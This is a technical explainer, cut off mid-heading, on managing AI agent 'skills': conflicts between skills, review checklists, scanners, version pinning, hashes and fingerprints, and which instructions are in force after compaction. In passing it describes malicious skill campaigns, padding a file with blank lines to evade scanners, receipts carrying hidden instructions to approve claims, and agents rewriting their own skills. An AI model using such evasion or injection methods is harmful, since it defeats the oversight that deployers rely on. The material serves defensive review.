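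Load order also affected the outcome, but the direction depended on the model. GPT-4.1 followed the first skill in 77% of takeovers, while Qwen2.5-7B did so in 24% and Phi-4-mini in 3%. Listing order hardly mattered in the Claude Code experiment, where the models chose which files to open, but once both skill bodies are in the context, their order can affect which rules the model follows. A deployer who doesn't control that order can't predict the result from the two files alone.

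Takeover also depended on the type of task. For database queries, no model showed takeover in more than 19% of outputs, because the two skills governed different parts of the query. For daily status updates, all seven models showed it in every output. The models differed widely on most other tasks. For commit messages, for example, takeover ranged from 19% to 100% of outputs.

Razmara and colleagues also altered the internal numbers of three small models to push them towards the skill they had ignored. This changed which skill the model followed in 38% to 49% of takeovers, but produced outputs that followed both skills in at most 13%. The models seem to treat the two skills as alternatives rather than combine them.

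SkillClash probably overstates how often this happens in practice. Its skills consist of strict formatting rules, most of its models are small, and even the larger two are well behind current ones. Razmara and colleagues also reanalysed the Claude Code runs that had used both skills, and found that they met about 8 percentage points fewer of the requirements exclusive to the installed skill than runs with that skill alone. The agents chose which skills to open, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

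### Blocking the other skill

If only one of the two skills should apply, the deployer can block the other with a hook. Yan and colleagues wrote a hook that blocks the agent's first attempt to open the similar skill and returns a message directing the model to use the installed skill. It keeps blocking the similar skill once the installed one is in use.

The agent's first attempt to open a skill is a good time to intervene, because the agent has rarely done any work by then. In 97% of the runs where the agent opened the similar skill first, it had not yet changed a file.

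The researchers tested the hook on 187 combinations of model and skill pair in which the model had previously opened the similar skill first. The hook refused access in 179 cases, and the model then switched to the installed skill in 96% of them. Across all runs, agents met 9.1 percentage points more of the exclusive requirements with the hook than without it, and task completion didn't fall.

The model's choice was also unstable in the runs without the hook. The test included only combinations in which the model had previously opened the similar skill first, but when these were repeated, it tried to do so in only 57.3% of runs.

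This remedy keeps one skill's rules and drops the other's. It also requires the deployer to know that the two skills conflict and decide in advance which should apply. That is easy when one skill is an outdated copy of the other, though deleting or disabling the copy would be simpler. The remedy doesn't suit the expense example if the agent must follow both the finance department's rules and the travel department's.

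### Keeping the rules of both skills

Razmara and colleagues compared several ways to make a model follow both skills once both are in its context. The table shows the share of the ten achievable rules that the models followed. A model that followed one skill perfectly and ignored the other would score 60%. An output counts as fully correct if it satisfies all ten rules.

| Remedy | Rules followed, small models | Rules followed, larger models | Fully correct, larger models | Whose rules remain |
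|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58–60% | 59–60% | 1% | Mostly one skill's |
| Instruction that one skill has priority | 62–65% | 63–71% | 0–9% | Mostly one skill's |
| Instruction to apply both | 69–78% | 88–89% | 21–22% | Both on larger models, with errors |
| One file listing both sets of rules, without examples | 66–79% | 86–90% | 19–30% | Both, with errors |
| Two files, each ending with an example that follows both | 91–94% | 90–96% | 60–76% | Both |
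| One file merged by Claude Opus 5.5 | 96–99% | 99% | 91–94% | Both |

Under the priority instruction, one named skill was to prevail in a conflict, and the models were to follow all other rules of both skills. The models still ignored most of the second skill, including rules that were compatible with the first. If a deployer writes "if these skills disagree, follow expense-report", the model may therefore also ignore the travel department's compatible rules.

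The "apply both" instruction described the skills as complementary and required a single output to follow every rule of both. It ended takeover on the two larger models, but they satisfied both entangled rules in only 32% to 38% of outputs and often resolved the contradiction in favour of the wrong skill. Having the models write with one skill and then revise with the other didn't help, as they followed only 53% to 67% of the achievable rules.

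#### How to merge two skills

The best results came from replacing the two skills with a single merged one. Claude Opus 5.5 read each pair and produced the new file in these steps:

1. It listed the rules of both skills and labelled the pairs that interact.
2. It kept the priority skill's side of each contradiction.
3. It wrote one combined rule for each entangled pair, such as "put the ticket reference directly before the sign-off".
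4. It copied the remaining rules word for word.
5. It added one worked example that followed the merged rules.

The quality of the merge depended heavily on which model wrote it. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled all 48 interacting pairs correctly, while the other seven models got between 2 and 39 right. Typical errors included missing an entangled pair and rewriting two independent rules as one. For these models, a plain request to merge the files worked about as well as the separate steps, or better. When each model used its own plain merge, it followed 71% to 95% of the achievable rules.

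Here too, much of the effect came from the example. A correct example added 12 to 17 points to the share of rules followed, whereas an incorrect one added little or nothing. Copying the original examples into the merged file brought takeover back. A deployer who merges two skills should therefore write a new example and check it against every rule.

Deployers also need to find overlapping skills before they can merge them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has a command, /doctor prompt-audit, that has the model check skills and other instruction files for conflicts. Identical copies are easier to handle. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) describes a maintenance system that detects skills with identical bodies and merges them without using a language model, but this method can't reconcile two different procedures.

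Merging skills doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow every rule. Even with the files from Claude Opus 5.5, the weakest model produced a fully correct output just 68% of the time. SkillClash tests only single pieces of text, so it doesn't show how well merging works for procedures with many tool calls. If the finance and travel departments merge their skills, the deployer should still enforce the validation step with a hook.

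Merging also creates a third document that someone has to maintain. If the finance department changes its original skill, the agent will keep following the old rule in the merged file until someone updates that file too.

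## Reviewing a skill and keeping the reviewed version in use

A merged skill, like any new or edited one, needs review before agents use it. A reviewer can read the skill's instructions, run its scripts, and test an agent with it on sample requests. Reading the instructions makes it fairly certain what they say, but testing only gives an estimate of how the agent will behave, because agents sometimes ignore a skill or skip part of it. None of these checks covers later versions of the files.

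### Checking the files

Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for administrators, lists seven features to look for in a skill before approving it:

| Feature | Concern | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts | High | They run with full access to the agent's environment |
| Instructions to ignore safety rules, hide actions or behave differently under certain conditions | High | They can bypass security controls |
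| References to MCP tools | High | They extend the skill's reach to outside services |
| Web addresses or network commands | High | They can send data out |
| Passwords or keys in the files | High | They end up in the version history and the model's context |
| File paths outside the skill's folder | Medium | The agent may open data it doesn't need |
| Instructions to use tools | Medium | The reviewer has to check what each operation does |

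The expense skill has at least two of these features, a script and an instruction to run it. Most skills worth using probably have at least one. In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe their library of 163 research skills, 105 of which contain scripts. The list is therefore more useful for deciding where to read closely than which skills to reject.

Anthropic's checklist also has the reviewer read every file in the folder, run the scripts in an isolated environment and compare the results with the skill's description. Some risks appear only when the reviewer considers several instructions together. For example, a skill that reads private files and uses the network could send those files to an outsider. The checklist applies to skills from colleagues as well as strangers, and Anthropic advises against letting authors review their own skills.

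These are mostly security checks. A reviewer could complete all of them without noticing that validate.py contains last year's spending limit, so someone from the finance department also needs to review the procedure.

### Testing an agent with the skill

Anthropic recommends testing five things before approval. The examples below apply them to the expense agent.

| Dimension | What to test | Example of a failure |
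|---|---|---|
| Triggering | Whether the agent loads the skill for the right requests and only those | It loads the skill to summarise an article about expense fraud |
| Isolation | Whether the skill works on its own | SKILL.md refers to a policy FAQ that isn't in the folder |
| Coexistence | Whether adding the skill makes other skills work less well | Its description is so broad that the agent stops loading the travel skill |
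| Instruction following | Whether the agent carries out the steps | It files a claim without running validate.py |
| Output quality | Whether the result is correct and useful | It files the claim with the date missing |

The guide asks authors to supply three to five test requests per skill, including some that should trigger it, some that shouldn't and some that are unclear. That is enough to catch a broken skill but not an occasional failure. If the agent skips validation on 10% of claims, the deployer would need 29 test claims for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Running each test request many times, with a program to check the important steps, would make the test much more informative.

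Anthropic also recommends testing each skill on every model the organisation uses. Tests of a new skill alongside existing ones should include the existing skills' test requests, because Yan and colleagues found that a new skill can displace an old one while the task still succeeds.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes recording in a skill's metadata how far its review went, so that the harness can act on it. Every skill starts as "unverified". It becomes "declared" when a trusted person has examined it and vouches that it will take only the kinds of action it lists. It becomes "tested" if it also passes tests designed to provoke other actions. The final level, "formal", requires a machine-checked proof, which Metere calls aspirational.

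With an unverified skill, a person has to approve every action that the harness can't undo, such as sending an email. With a declared or tested skill, the harness automatically approves the listed actions and records them. Metere argues that people who must approve everything soon approve requests without reading them, so a careful review can make the remaining approvals more meaningful. The harness still can't check whether a listed action is the right one, so a skill that is allowed to file claims can file a wrong one.

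### What automated scans miss

Large organisations often use scanning software because they have too many skills to read. Anthropic offers customers on its Enterprise plan a scan that looks for hidden code, transfers of data to outside services and instructions that tamper with the model's safeguards. The software blocks a skill that fails or hasn't finished its scan, and shows a caution notice if the result is uncertain.

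The scan covers skills that members upload or edit in claude.ai and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. It doesn't cover:

- skills that someone uploads through Anthropic's programming interface (API), including from its web console;
- skills that were already in the organisation when it turned scanning on;
- organisations that manage their own encryption keys, have an agreement that Anthropic retains none of their data, or use the settings for US health privacy law.

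A company that builds its own expense agent on the API therefore gets no scan, even if the company's chat users do. Anthropic tells API customers to rely on the checklist and on version pinning, which fixes the agent to one version of a skill.

Scanning can also reduce human review. Anthropic warns in its enterprise guide that scanning doesn't replace the checklist. But according to Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization*, Enterprise organisations with scanning on have a default publishing rule called "Open", which lets an employee's skill enter the shared library as soon as it passes the scan, without an owner's approval. Organisations without scanning have a default rule that requires approval.

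The two documents also differ on skills that fail. The enterprise guide says owners can permit some of them, while the other document says a blocked skill cannot be approved for the organisation "at this time". An administrator should test what happens before relying on either.

Outside evidence suggests that scans work better as a prompt for human review than as a substitute for it. Adversa AI's *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 explained* reports that a malicious skill got past all eight open-source scanners the company tested. The scanners also flagged between 9% and 62% of legitimate skills. Adversa AI sells security services, so it has an interest in showing that free tools fail. However, it also cites tests in which another firm, Trail of Bits, got past every scanner it tried. In one case, the testers put 100,000 blank lines before the harmful part of a file, and the scanner stopped reading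 before it got there.

False alarms matter because malicious skills are rare. A study cited in OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones. A scanner that caught all 157 and flagged 9% of the rest would raise about 9,000 alarms, fewer than 2% of them correct. The true number of malicious skills may be higher, but reviewers would still spend most of their time on harmless ones.

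Some tools are designed to detect more than pattern matching can. *Trust No Skill*, from the security research team Unit 42, describes a method that compares a skill's stated purpose with what its code and instructions do. When Unit 42 applied the method to a public registry, most skills departed from their declared behaviour. A mismatch can result from carelessness rather than hostile intent, so a person still needs to judge it.

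In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, Bhardwaj (2026) aims to prove, within a simplified model of how skills run, that a skill can't use resources beyond those it declares. On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, his tool raised no false alarms and missed 20 malicious skills, for an F1 score of 96.15%. Bhardwaj also reports that one of the more advanced parts of the analysis, which tracks how information flows through a skill, caught nothing that pattern matching had missed. The benchmark result is therefore little evidence of whether the tool would recognise a new kind of attack.

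### OWASP's list of risks

OWASP, a nonprofit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, published a draft list for agent skills in June 2026:

| Risk | What it means | Severity | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | Someone publishes a skill that is meant to do harm | Critical | Signatures, scans by the registry |
| Supply chain compromise | An attacker takes over a publisher's account, a registry or a package that the skill needs | Critical | Records of origin, public logs of changes |
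| Over-privileged skills | A skill has more access than its job requires | High | A minimal list of permissions |
| Insecure metadata | The name, author or stated permissions are false | High | Automatic checks of the metadata |
| Unsafe deserialization | The software that reads a skill's file can be tricked into running data as code | High | Safer file readers |
| Weak isolation | The skill runs without barriers between it and the rest of the computer | High | Containers |
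| Update drift | Fixes never arrive, or harmful updates arrive automatically | Medium | Pinning, hash checks |
| Poor scanning | Scanners miss harmful instructions in ordinary prose | Medium | Scans that examine meaning and behaviour |
| No governance | Nobody knows which skills are in use or who approved them | Medium | An inventory, audits |
| Cross-platform reuse | Security settings disappear when a skill moves to another product | Medium | A common format, a new review |

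At least three of these risks (weak isolation, update drift and missing governance) depend on how an organisation runs its agents rather than on the skill's files, so a reviewer can't find them by reading SKILL.md.

OWASP's main example of a malicious campaign is ClawHavoc, which placed 1,184 harmful skills in the registry for the OpenClaw agent in early 2026. At the campaign's peak, five of the seven most downloaded skills were malware. Anyone with a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account could publish there.

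A company that writes its own skills faces different risks. Adversa AI examined nine public incidents with AI coding agents between June 2025 and July 2026, and none involved a malicious skill. The agents did damage with legitimate tools because they had too much access.

According to Adversa AI, which helped review the list, OWASP released version 1.0 of it on 17 August 2026. This version drops the severity ratings until a new scoring system is ready. It also replaces the entry on unsafe deserialization with one on "untrusted external instructions", which covers skills that send the agent to a web page for further directions.

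### Reviewing sets of skills

The combination argument challenges the whole practice of reviewing skills separately. An agent can load any selection of the skills available to it, and one skill can change what the agent does with another. Each skill is either in the context or not, so *n* skills can form 2ⁿ different sets. Anthropic's API accepts up to 20 skills per request, which gives

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

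Reviewing each skill alone covers 20 of these sets, and testing with no skills covers one more. Testing the rest would take almost two years at a minute per set. Even that would be incomplete, since Razmara and colleagues found that the order of two skills in the context can determine which one the model follows.

The usual reply is that very few of these sets occur in practice. An agent has little reason to combine a skill for expense claims with one for designing logos. Kassis and colleagues' library provides some evidence for this. Its 163 skills could form more than 10⁴⁹ sets, but its documentation describes 46 workflows, each naming 5 to 16 skills, with a median of 10. Some combinations also recur, with 147 of the 13,203 possible pairs appearing in three or more workflows.

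The workflows are the library's own examples, though, and Kassis and colleagues don't present them as a record of what agents did. An agent also might not load every skill that a workflow names. If it can miss any of ten skills, the workflow can lead to 1,024 different sets of loaded skills. In the routing experiments, agents missed skills often enough that a reviewer can't assume an agent will load the full set.

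A deployer can reduce the number further by giving each role its own bundle of skills, as Anthropic recommends. If a company divides 20 skills into four separate bundles of five, each bundle has 32 possible sets, for a total of at most 128. The number of pairs to test falls from 190 to 40. At 30 runs per pair, testing takes 1,200 runs instead of 5,700, which is realistic for automated tests.

Merging narrow skills reduces the number of combinations an agent can load. Anthropic gives the example of merging three sales skills into one called sales-operations, once tests confirm that the combined skill works as well. This reduces the possible combinations from eight to two, including the case where no skill is loaded.

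Bundles help only if the agent can't load skills from outside them. On the API, the deployer's software lists the available skills in each request, so it can enforce a bundle. In Claude's apps, Enterprise administrators can package a role's skills as a plugin and assign it to a group, but they also have to turn off user-created skills, or employees can add their own. Some tasks, such as a salesperson's travel claim, will still cross roles. A skill that belongs to two bundles needs testing in both.

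Reviewing each skill individually isn't enough, because skills that work alone can conflict when combined. A deployer can also test all pairs within a bundle and the larger sets that come up most often. Yan and colleagues and Razmara and colleagues tested conflicts between two skills, so their results don't show how often three skills conflict when every pair among them works.

### Why approval covers only the exact text

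The size of an edit to ordinary prose is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose a reviewer approves the expense skill with the line "Before filing a claim, run scripts/validate.py on it", and someone later changes "Before" to "After". An agent following the edited skill would file claims before checking them. Deleting "Never" from the skill's last line would turn a prohibition into an order to file claims that fail the check.

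An edit to a skill's metadata can matter as much as an edit to its instructions. If the author changes the description from "staff expense claims" to "anything about money", the agent may start loading the skill for invoices and payroll, even though the instructions are the same. Anthropic therefore advises organisations to treat every update as a new deployment that needs a full security review and a full set of tests.

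#### An unpinned skill in Anthropic's API

A deployer can follow that advice only if the agent keeps using the reviewed version in the meantime. In Anthropic's API, this depends on one field in the request. The following request makes the expense skill available without pinning it (the IDs here are invented):

```
"skills": [
  {"type": "custom",
   "skill_id": "skill_01Expense"}
]
```

This one pins it:

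```
"skills": [
  {"type": "custom",
   "skill_id": "skill_01Expense",
   "version": "skver_01Reviewed"}
]
```

According to Anthropic's *Using Agent Skills with the API*, a request without a version uses the newest one, as does a request that specifies "latest". Custom skills belong to a workspace, an area that a group of colleagues shares. The problem can arise as follows:

1. On Monday, the finance department reviews the expense skill, and the company puts the agent into use with the unpinned request.
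2. On Tuesday, a developer in the same workspace uploads a draft with a new procedure for foreign receipts.
3. The agent's next request uses the draft. Nobody has changed the agent's code or approved a deployment.

The draft may also lack files, because each upload through the API replaces the whole skill. If the developer uploads only the edited SKILL.md, the new version has no validate.py, although its instructions still include running it.

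Anthropic recommends pinning a skill's version in production and using "latest" during development. But most of the sample requests in its guide use "latest", so a developer who copies one of these gets an unpinned skill. Anthropic's skills for spreadsheets, slides and other documents also change when Anthropic releases an update, unless the request specifies a dated version.

Pinning doesn't protect the stored version from deletion. When someone deletes a skill, the API now deletes all its versions too. During the feature's test period, the API blocked the deletion of any skill that still had versions, and Anthropic advises customers who relied on this to add their own check. A deployer should keep a separate copy of every approved version, both to restore the agent and to have the text for a later investigation. Anthropic's *Versions* page lists an API command that downloads a version's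 contents.

#### Updates in Claude's apps

When an organisation using Claude's apps requires review, an employee submits a fixed version of a skill, and the reviewer sees every file and what has changed since the last approved version. The author can keep editing a private copy, but everyone else stays on the approved version until an owner approves a new one.

Skills can bypass this process in two ways. An owner's submissions go straight to the library without review, despite Anthropic's advice that authors shouldn't review their own skills. Employees can also share a skill directly with colleagues if the organisation allows it. Anthropic notes that recipients then get each new version automatically the next time they use the skill, and nobody has to approve it. The organisation's audit log records that someone shared the skill, but not its contents.

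### Ways to identify "the same skill"

To keep a reviewed skill in use, software must check whether the skill an agent is about to load is the one the reviewer approved. It can do this in several ways, which give different results.

- A **name** is the label in the skill's metadata. Anyone can reuse it, and the display names in Anthropic's API don't have to be unique even within a workspace.
- A **declared version** is a number that the author writes in the file, such as 1.0.0. It changes only when the author remembers to change it. The version IDs in Anthropic's API are more reliable because the system creates one for each upload.
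- A **content hash** is a short code computed from the exact contents of the files. Any edit changes it, including an extra space.
- A **signature** is a code that a person or organisation creates from the files with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the files and whether they have changed since.
- A **lockfile** lists every skill an agent should have, usually with its version and hash. Bhardwaj's version also records the other packages that each skill needs, a trust score and the result of his analysis.
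- A **fingerprint** is a code designed to stay similar when the skill changes a little.

Version numbers, content hashes and signatures can be used together. In a March draft of its list, OWASP proposed a common skill format with a separate field for each.

#### How a fingerprint works

Liu, Wu and Li (2026), in *Per-Component Skill Identity*, designed a fingerprint because a hash can show that two skills differ but not by how much. Their system works as follows:

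1. It divides the skill into its written instructions, its code and its tool declarations.
2. An embedding model turns each part into 768 numbers.
3. The system reduces those numbers to 320 bits (ones and zeros). Each bit records which side of a randomly placed boundary the numbers fall on, so texts with similar meanings share most of their bits.
4. To compare two skills, it counts how many bits differ in each part.

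If *d* bits differ, the similarity of that part is

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d}{320}$$

A part that differs in 32 bits has a similarity of 0.90. Even unrelated parts typically score around 0.68 because all skills share some vocabulary, so a score of 0.70 indicates almost no relationship.

The complete fingerprint takes up at most 120 bytes. To produce a single score, the system calculates a weighted average, with weights of 0.30 for instructions, 0.35 for code and 0.20 for tools. A score of 0.85 or more counts as a match. If only one of the skills has a part, that part scores zero, so an otherwise identical copy without its tool declarations scores 0.65 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.76, and doesn't match.

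Liu, Wu and Li had a language model rewrite five skills in ten ways each, including paraphrasing the instructions and translating the code into another programming language. The fingerprint matched 49 or 50 of the 50 rewrites to their originals, depending on the run. A method that compares the characters in the text matched 45 at its best setting. The researchers didn't check whether the rewritten code still worked. They also tested only ten unrelated pairs in each run, so the fingerprint's rate of false matches remains uncertain.

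#### Four changes compared

The expense skill can show how the methods differ. In each case below, the reviewer has approved the original, and the agent is about to load something else:

- **Renamed copy:** someone copies the folder and changes only the skill's name.
- **One-word edit:** someone changes "Before filing" to "After filing" in SKILL.md.
- **Changed script:** someone raises the spending limit in validate.py and leaves SKILL.md alone.
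- **Malicious fork:** an attacker copies the skill, adds an instruction to send receipts to an outside address, and keeps the name and version number.

| Method | Renamed copy | One-word edit | Changed script | Malicious fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| Declared version | Same | Same, unless the author updates it | Same, unless the author updates it | Same |
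| Content hash | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| Signature | Invalid | Invalid until someone signs again | Invalid until someone signs again | Invalid, or valid with another signer's key |
| Lockfile with hashes | Not listed | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Fingerprint | Match | Match | Probably a match | Usually a match with the original |

The results for hashes, signatures and lockfiles assume that they cover the whole folder. A hash of SKILL.md alone would miss the changed script.

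A hash is the right test of whether an agent has the approved files, since it detects all four changes, but it doesn't distinguish between them. The renamed copy is harmless in itself and the fork is an attack, yet both change the hash. Anthropic recommends computing hashes at review and checking them again at deployment.

A signature also identifies who approved the files. An attacker can sign a fork with their own key, and it will pass verification unless the software checks that the signer is on the deployer's list of trusted signers. A genuine signature shows only that the signer endorsed the files. Metere stresses that it doesn't show whether the skill behaves as described in its metadata.

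An old signature also stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the skill, so an attacker could reinstall the flawed version. Metere's design prevents this by numbering the versions and rejecting any that is older than one the software has already seen. That rule complicates Anthropic's advice to keep the previous version ready in case a new one fails, because the deployer would have to sign the old contents again under a higher number before reinstalling them.

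A lockfile is the only method here that covers the whole library. Adding a skill named travel-claims doesn't change the hash of expense-report, although it may affect how the agent uses expense-report. Software that compares the library with the lockfile will find the added skill.

It is dangerous for a deployer to approve files using the fingerprint, because replacing "Before" with "After" would barely change it. When a hash doesn't match, the fingerprint can help a reviewer identify the approved skill that the new one resembles, and its separate scores can show whether to start with the instructions, the code or the tools. On a benchmark of 906 skills, it recognised 93% of the artificially tampered ones as copies of a known original. Liu, Wu and Li note that a reviewer still needs exact hashes to establish which parts haven't changed.

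Fingerprints are much less helpful against attackers who write their own skills. Only 3 of 44 malicious skills that researchers had found in public resembled any harmless skill in the collection. Comparing fingerprints also showed that a name doesn't reliably identify a skill. Two public skills called prompt-optimizer had a similarity of 0.265. One improved a prompt in several rounds, while the other changed the prompt's style in a single pass.

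### Keeping a skill fixed during a session

Checking a hash when a session starts doesn't detect later changes to the files. Some agent products reload skills while running, and Adversa AI warns that this can bring a harmful update into a session without a restart. An agent that can edit files may also be able to edit its own skills.

A change during a session can also leave the agent with parts of two versions, because it opens supporting files later than SKILL.md. If the finance department updates SKILL.md and the policy FAQ at the same time, an agent that loaded the skill earlier could combine the old instructions with the new FAQ, even though no reviewer approved the two together.

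Metere proposes that nothing may change a skill between the start and the end of a session. His rule works as follows:

1. At startup, before the agent reads any outside text, the harness checks each skill's signature, signer and permissions. It rejects any skill that fails.
2. The harness then fixes the set of available skills. Adding another requires a restart.
3. The model can still choose when to bring a skill's instructions into its context, but it can't change the skill's text, permissions or review status.
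4. If the agent tries to edit a skill, the harness treats this as an action that it can't undo and asks for approval. It records the hashes of the old and new contents and the decision, even if the answer is no.
5. If the answer is yes, the edited skill counts as a new one and needs verification before the next session.

Without such a rule, an agent could rewrite a verified skill, and the harness would still treat it as verified. The rule also makes a later investigation easier, because one hash per skill identifies its contents for the whole session.

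Keeping skills unchanged during a session has drawbacks, however. An agent that writes a useful new skill can't use it until the next session. A long-running agent also keeps an outdated policy or a known security flaw until someone restarts it. Deployers who adopt this rule therefore need a way to end sessions quickly when they withdraw a skill.

### What pinning leaves open

A pinned skill has the same text every time, but the agent's behaviour also depends on things outside the folder.

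The model is the most important of these. If the deployer switches to another model, the skill's hash stays the same, but the agent may load the skill less often, follow fewer of its steps or be easier to deceive. Adversa AI notes that resistance to hidden instructions depends on the model, so a skill that was safe with one model can be unsafe with a weaker one. Anthropic recommends rerunning a skill's tests periodically as models and workflows change. Its suggested register of skills includes each skill's owner, version, dependencies and latest test results. The deployer should also record which model was used in those tests, so that reviewers can tell when a change of model has made the results outdated.

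The tools a skill uses can change too. If the expense skill tells the agent to file claims through an MCP connection, and the company that runs the service changes an amount field from dollars to cents, the approved instructions will produce claims for the wrong amount. OWASP recommends pinning the software packages that a skill needs to exact hashes. This works for code on the deployer's own machines, but not for a service that another company can change at any time. For such a service, the deployer can run a few test claims each day and stop the agent if the results change.

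If the expense skill tells the agent to follow a policy on a web page, whoever controls that page can change part of the procedure after the review, and every agent that uses the skill will receive the new text. The skill's hash and signature will still be correct. Adversa AI recommends copying the page into the skill's folder, or saving the page's hash at review and checking it each time the agent loads the skill. The software should treat the check as failed if the page has changed or redirects elsewhere.

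That remedy works for a policy page, which should stay the same between reviews, but not for material that differs with every task. An employee's receipt might contain hidden instructions for the agent to approve the claim, and nobody can review receipts in advance. Metere limits what the agent can do after reading such material. His harness blocks any action not on the skill's approved list, so a receipt couldn't make the expense agent send files to an outside address. But filing claims is on the list, so the agent could still file a false claim unless a separate check stops it.

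## What it means for an instruction to be in force

A hash check can establish which version of a skill a deployer approved and installed. After an incident, a reviewer also wants to know which instructions were in force when the agent acted, and "in force" can mean at least six things:

| Sense | Meaning | Question it answers for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | The skill was in a place where the harness looks for skills | Could the agent have used the instruction at all? |
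| Listed | The model received the skill's name, and usually its description | Did the model have the information it needed to choose the skill? |
| Loaded | The instruction's text entered the context at some point | Did the model ever receive the instruction? |
| Present | The text was in the context for the model call that produced the action | Did the model have the instruction when it chose this action? |
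| Followed | The action matched the instruction | Did the agent do as instructed? |
| Governing | The deployer's policy required the agent to apply the instruction here | What should the agent have done? |

Files and traces can show whether an instruction was installed, listed, loaded, present or followed. Whether it was governing depends on the deployer's policy, which a trace doesn't contain. To explain an agent's behaviour, a reviewer should start with the instructions that were present, but deciding whether the agent did wrong requires knowing which ones were governing.

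These terms apply to single instructions, because part of a skill can drop out of the context while the rest stays. The relevant time is when the model is called. If the agent requests a refund at 10:19 and a manager approves it at 10:31, the reviewer needs the context from 10:19.

The senses usually hold in the order of the table, but not always. A user can activate a skill that its author has hidden from the model's list. An agent can also follow an instruction it never received, because it would have acted that way anyway.

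### One refund, several answers

Suppose a company's refund skill has two versions. Version 1 lets the agent refund up to $200 without a manager's approval, and version 2 lowers the limit to $100. The agent refunds $150 without asking for approval.

| Time | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9:55 | The session starts | The model receives the name and description from version 1 |
| 10:02 | A colleague uploads version 2 | Version 2 becomes the newest version |
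| 10:04 | The agent loads the refund skill | The text of one version enters the context |
| 10:20 | The harness compacts the session | The text may stay, shrink or disappear |
| 10:31 | The agent refunds $150 | |

The version that the agent loads at 10:04 depends on when the product chooses it. Solace, whose Agent Mesh software runs agents for companies, describes a system that periodically checks skill files for changes and sends edited skills to running agents without a restart. A skill that an agent has already loaded stays as it was until the agent loads it again or starts a new session. Other products choose the version earlier, or choose again at every request:

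| When the product chooses the version | Example | Version loaded at 10:04 | Does the refund comply with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In advance | An API request that the deployer has pinned to version 1 | 1 | Yes |
| At the start of the session | The rule that Metere proposes | 1 | Yes |
| At each request | Anthropic's API with no version in the request | 2 | No |
| At each load | Agent Mesh, once it has detected the upload | 2 | No |

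Small differences in timing change which instructions are in force. If the agent had loaded the skill in Agent Mesh at 10:01, it would have kept version 1 even after version 2 was uploaded at 10:02. Loading the skill again at 10:25 would then have added version 2 to the same session.

Pinning an agent's version doesn't necessarily pin the versions of its skills. According to Anthropic's *Create Session*, a session started with only an agent's ID keeps the agent version that was newest when the session began. Each skill in the agent's configuration has a separate version field, which Anthropic sets to the latest version if the deployer leaves it empty. A deployer who wants version 1 throughout should therefore specify the skill's version as well as the agent's.

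If a product reads the newest version at each load, version 2 is installed at 10:31 and is the only version the agent has loaded. The refund breaks version 2's limit. It complies with version 1, but version 1's limit can't explain the agent's behaviour, because the model received only that version's name and description. Whether version 2's limit was present at 10:31 depends on what happened at 10:20.

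The governing version can differ from the one the agent loaded. If version 2 was an unapproved draft, version 1 governed, and the company's policy allowed the refund even though the agent had loaded a text that forbade it. If the finance department had announced that the new limit applied from 10:00, version 2 governed in every product, including those that gave the agent version 1. An agent given version 1 still obeyed its instructions, and the fault lies in how the company introduced the change. The company might also apply the limit in force when the customer asked for the refund. A deployer should decide before any incident when a new version takes effect and what happens to sessions already running.

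### What compaction does to a loaded skill

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes what compaction does to different kinds of text in Claude Code:

| Text | After compaction |
|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder | The harness reads it again from disk |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder | Absent until the model opens a file there |
| Body of an activated skill | Returns, up to 5,000 tokens per skill and 25,000 in total |
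| Other files the model has read or edited | Up to five return, with the most recently modified first |

If a skill is too long, Claude Code keeps the start and cuts the end. Suppose the refund skill has 8,000 tokens and states the $100 limit in its last paragraph. At 10:31 the context would still contain the refund skill, but without the limit. Anthropic advises authors to put the most important instructions near the top.

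The total limit can remove a skill completely. If the agent loaded six skills of 4,500 tokens each, starting with the refund skill, they would total 27,000 tokens and exceed the limit. Claude Code drops the oldest skills first, so it would drop the refund skill, however important it was to the next action.

Anthropic specifies that the main CLAUDE.md is restored from disk, so an edit made during the session takes effect at that point. It doesn't specify whether skill bodies are also restored from disk, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that a skill's text at 10:31 matches either its text at 10:04 or the current file.

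According to an older edition of the same documentation, the skills the agent has already activated also return after compaction, but the list of available skills does not. If a product works this way, a skill listed at 9:55 is no longer listed when the agent first needs it at 10:25. A reviewer who checked only the start of the session would wrongly blame the model for ignoring it.

A deployer can protect an important rule with a hook that inserts text after every compaction. Anthropic's example reminds the model of a project's conventions. But the hook contains a second copy of the rule, so someone has to update it whenever the skill changes. For a spending limit, a hook that blocks unapproved refunds above $100 is safer, because compaction doesn't affect it.

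Products that don't restore skills depend more on the summary. Bousetouane (2026) warns in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* that compression can remove details an agent needs for safety, compliance or tool use. A summary might keep "handling a refund under the company's procedure" but omit the limit or restate it incorrectly. The agent is then working from instructions that a model wrote during the session and that nobody reviewed.

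### Hard cases

The table applies the senses to five cases in which a single yes-or-no answer would mislead. It leaves out "followed" because the agent could comply or not in any of these cases.

| Case | Listed | Loaded | Present at the action | Governing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction removed the skill's text | At the start | Yes | No, or only in part | Yes |
| The main agent loaded the skill, and a new subagent issued the refund | Yes | By the main agent only | No, unless the subagent loaded it too | Yes |
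| The agent opened SKILL.md as an ordinary file | Usually | Yes, but with no activation event | Yes, until compaction | Yes |
| Another skill replaced this one in the list, but the model read it anyway | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the policy |
| The agent needed the skill and never loaded it | Yes | No | No | Yes |

#### Subagents

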